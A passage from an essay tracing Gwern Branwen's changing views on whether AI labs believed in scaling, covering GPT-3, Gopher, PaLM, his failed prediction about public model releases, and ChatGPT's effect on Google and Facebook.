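In 2021 Branwen still held his original view of the labs. He wrote that there had been some imitation of GPT-3 but nothing much bigger, because nobody at the relevant corporations truly believed in scaling or wanted to commit the money. He thought even OpenAI had become complacent as it turned into a software business. The comment dates from late May 2021 at the earliest, since it mentions the $124 million that former OpenAI staff had just raised for Anthropic.

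He also said Jones's projects hadn't appeared because GPT-3 had already cost as much as an industrial research group could spend without special permission. Going much further needed a different sort of budget, though still only about a tenth of what a drug company might lose on one failed drug. This fits the record well, since Google could approve Meena routinely, but PaLM needed a decision at a higher level.

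The part about belief was already out of date for DeepMind, which had finished Gopher about five months earlier. Branwen more or less acknowledged this in 2022, after PaLM had come out. He wrote that both DeepMind and Google Brain had moved enormously towards scaling since May 2020, DeepMind fairly quickly, given when it apparently started Gopher, and Google Brain perhaps more slowly, despite Dean's enthusiasm. If so, he had been wrong about DeepMind in 2021 because he couldn't see what it had built.

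He added that he hadn't really expected anything else. That is hard to reconcile with *The Scaling Hypothesis*, where he thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophies because of GPT-3. He was right that his readers wouldn't start a race, but he underestimated the effect GPT-3 itself would have on the labs.

Branwen now thinks the decisive shock came later, with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. That May, he had predicted that the giant companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. He calls this his most important wrong prediction in a later note to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. ChatGPT panicked the giants into dropping their caution, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ordered Google Brain and DeepMind to merge and build a competitor. Branwen compares the shock to the Soviet launch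 of Sputnik and says nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw it, partly because people don't know in advance what will convince them.

Another forum writer went further in *Just Pivot to AI*, claiming that scaling was publicly visible but widely overlooked until ChatGPT convinced Facebook's researchers. The post cites no source, and Facebook had trained its copy of GPT-3 almost a year before ChatGPT appeared. But if the claim is even partly true, ChatGPT did more to hurry Facebook than two years of published papers, public demonstrations and essays.
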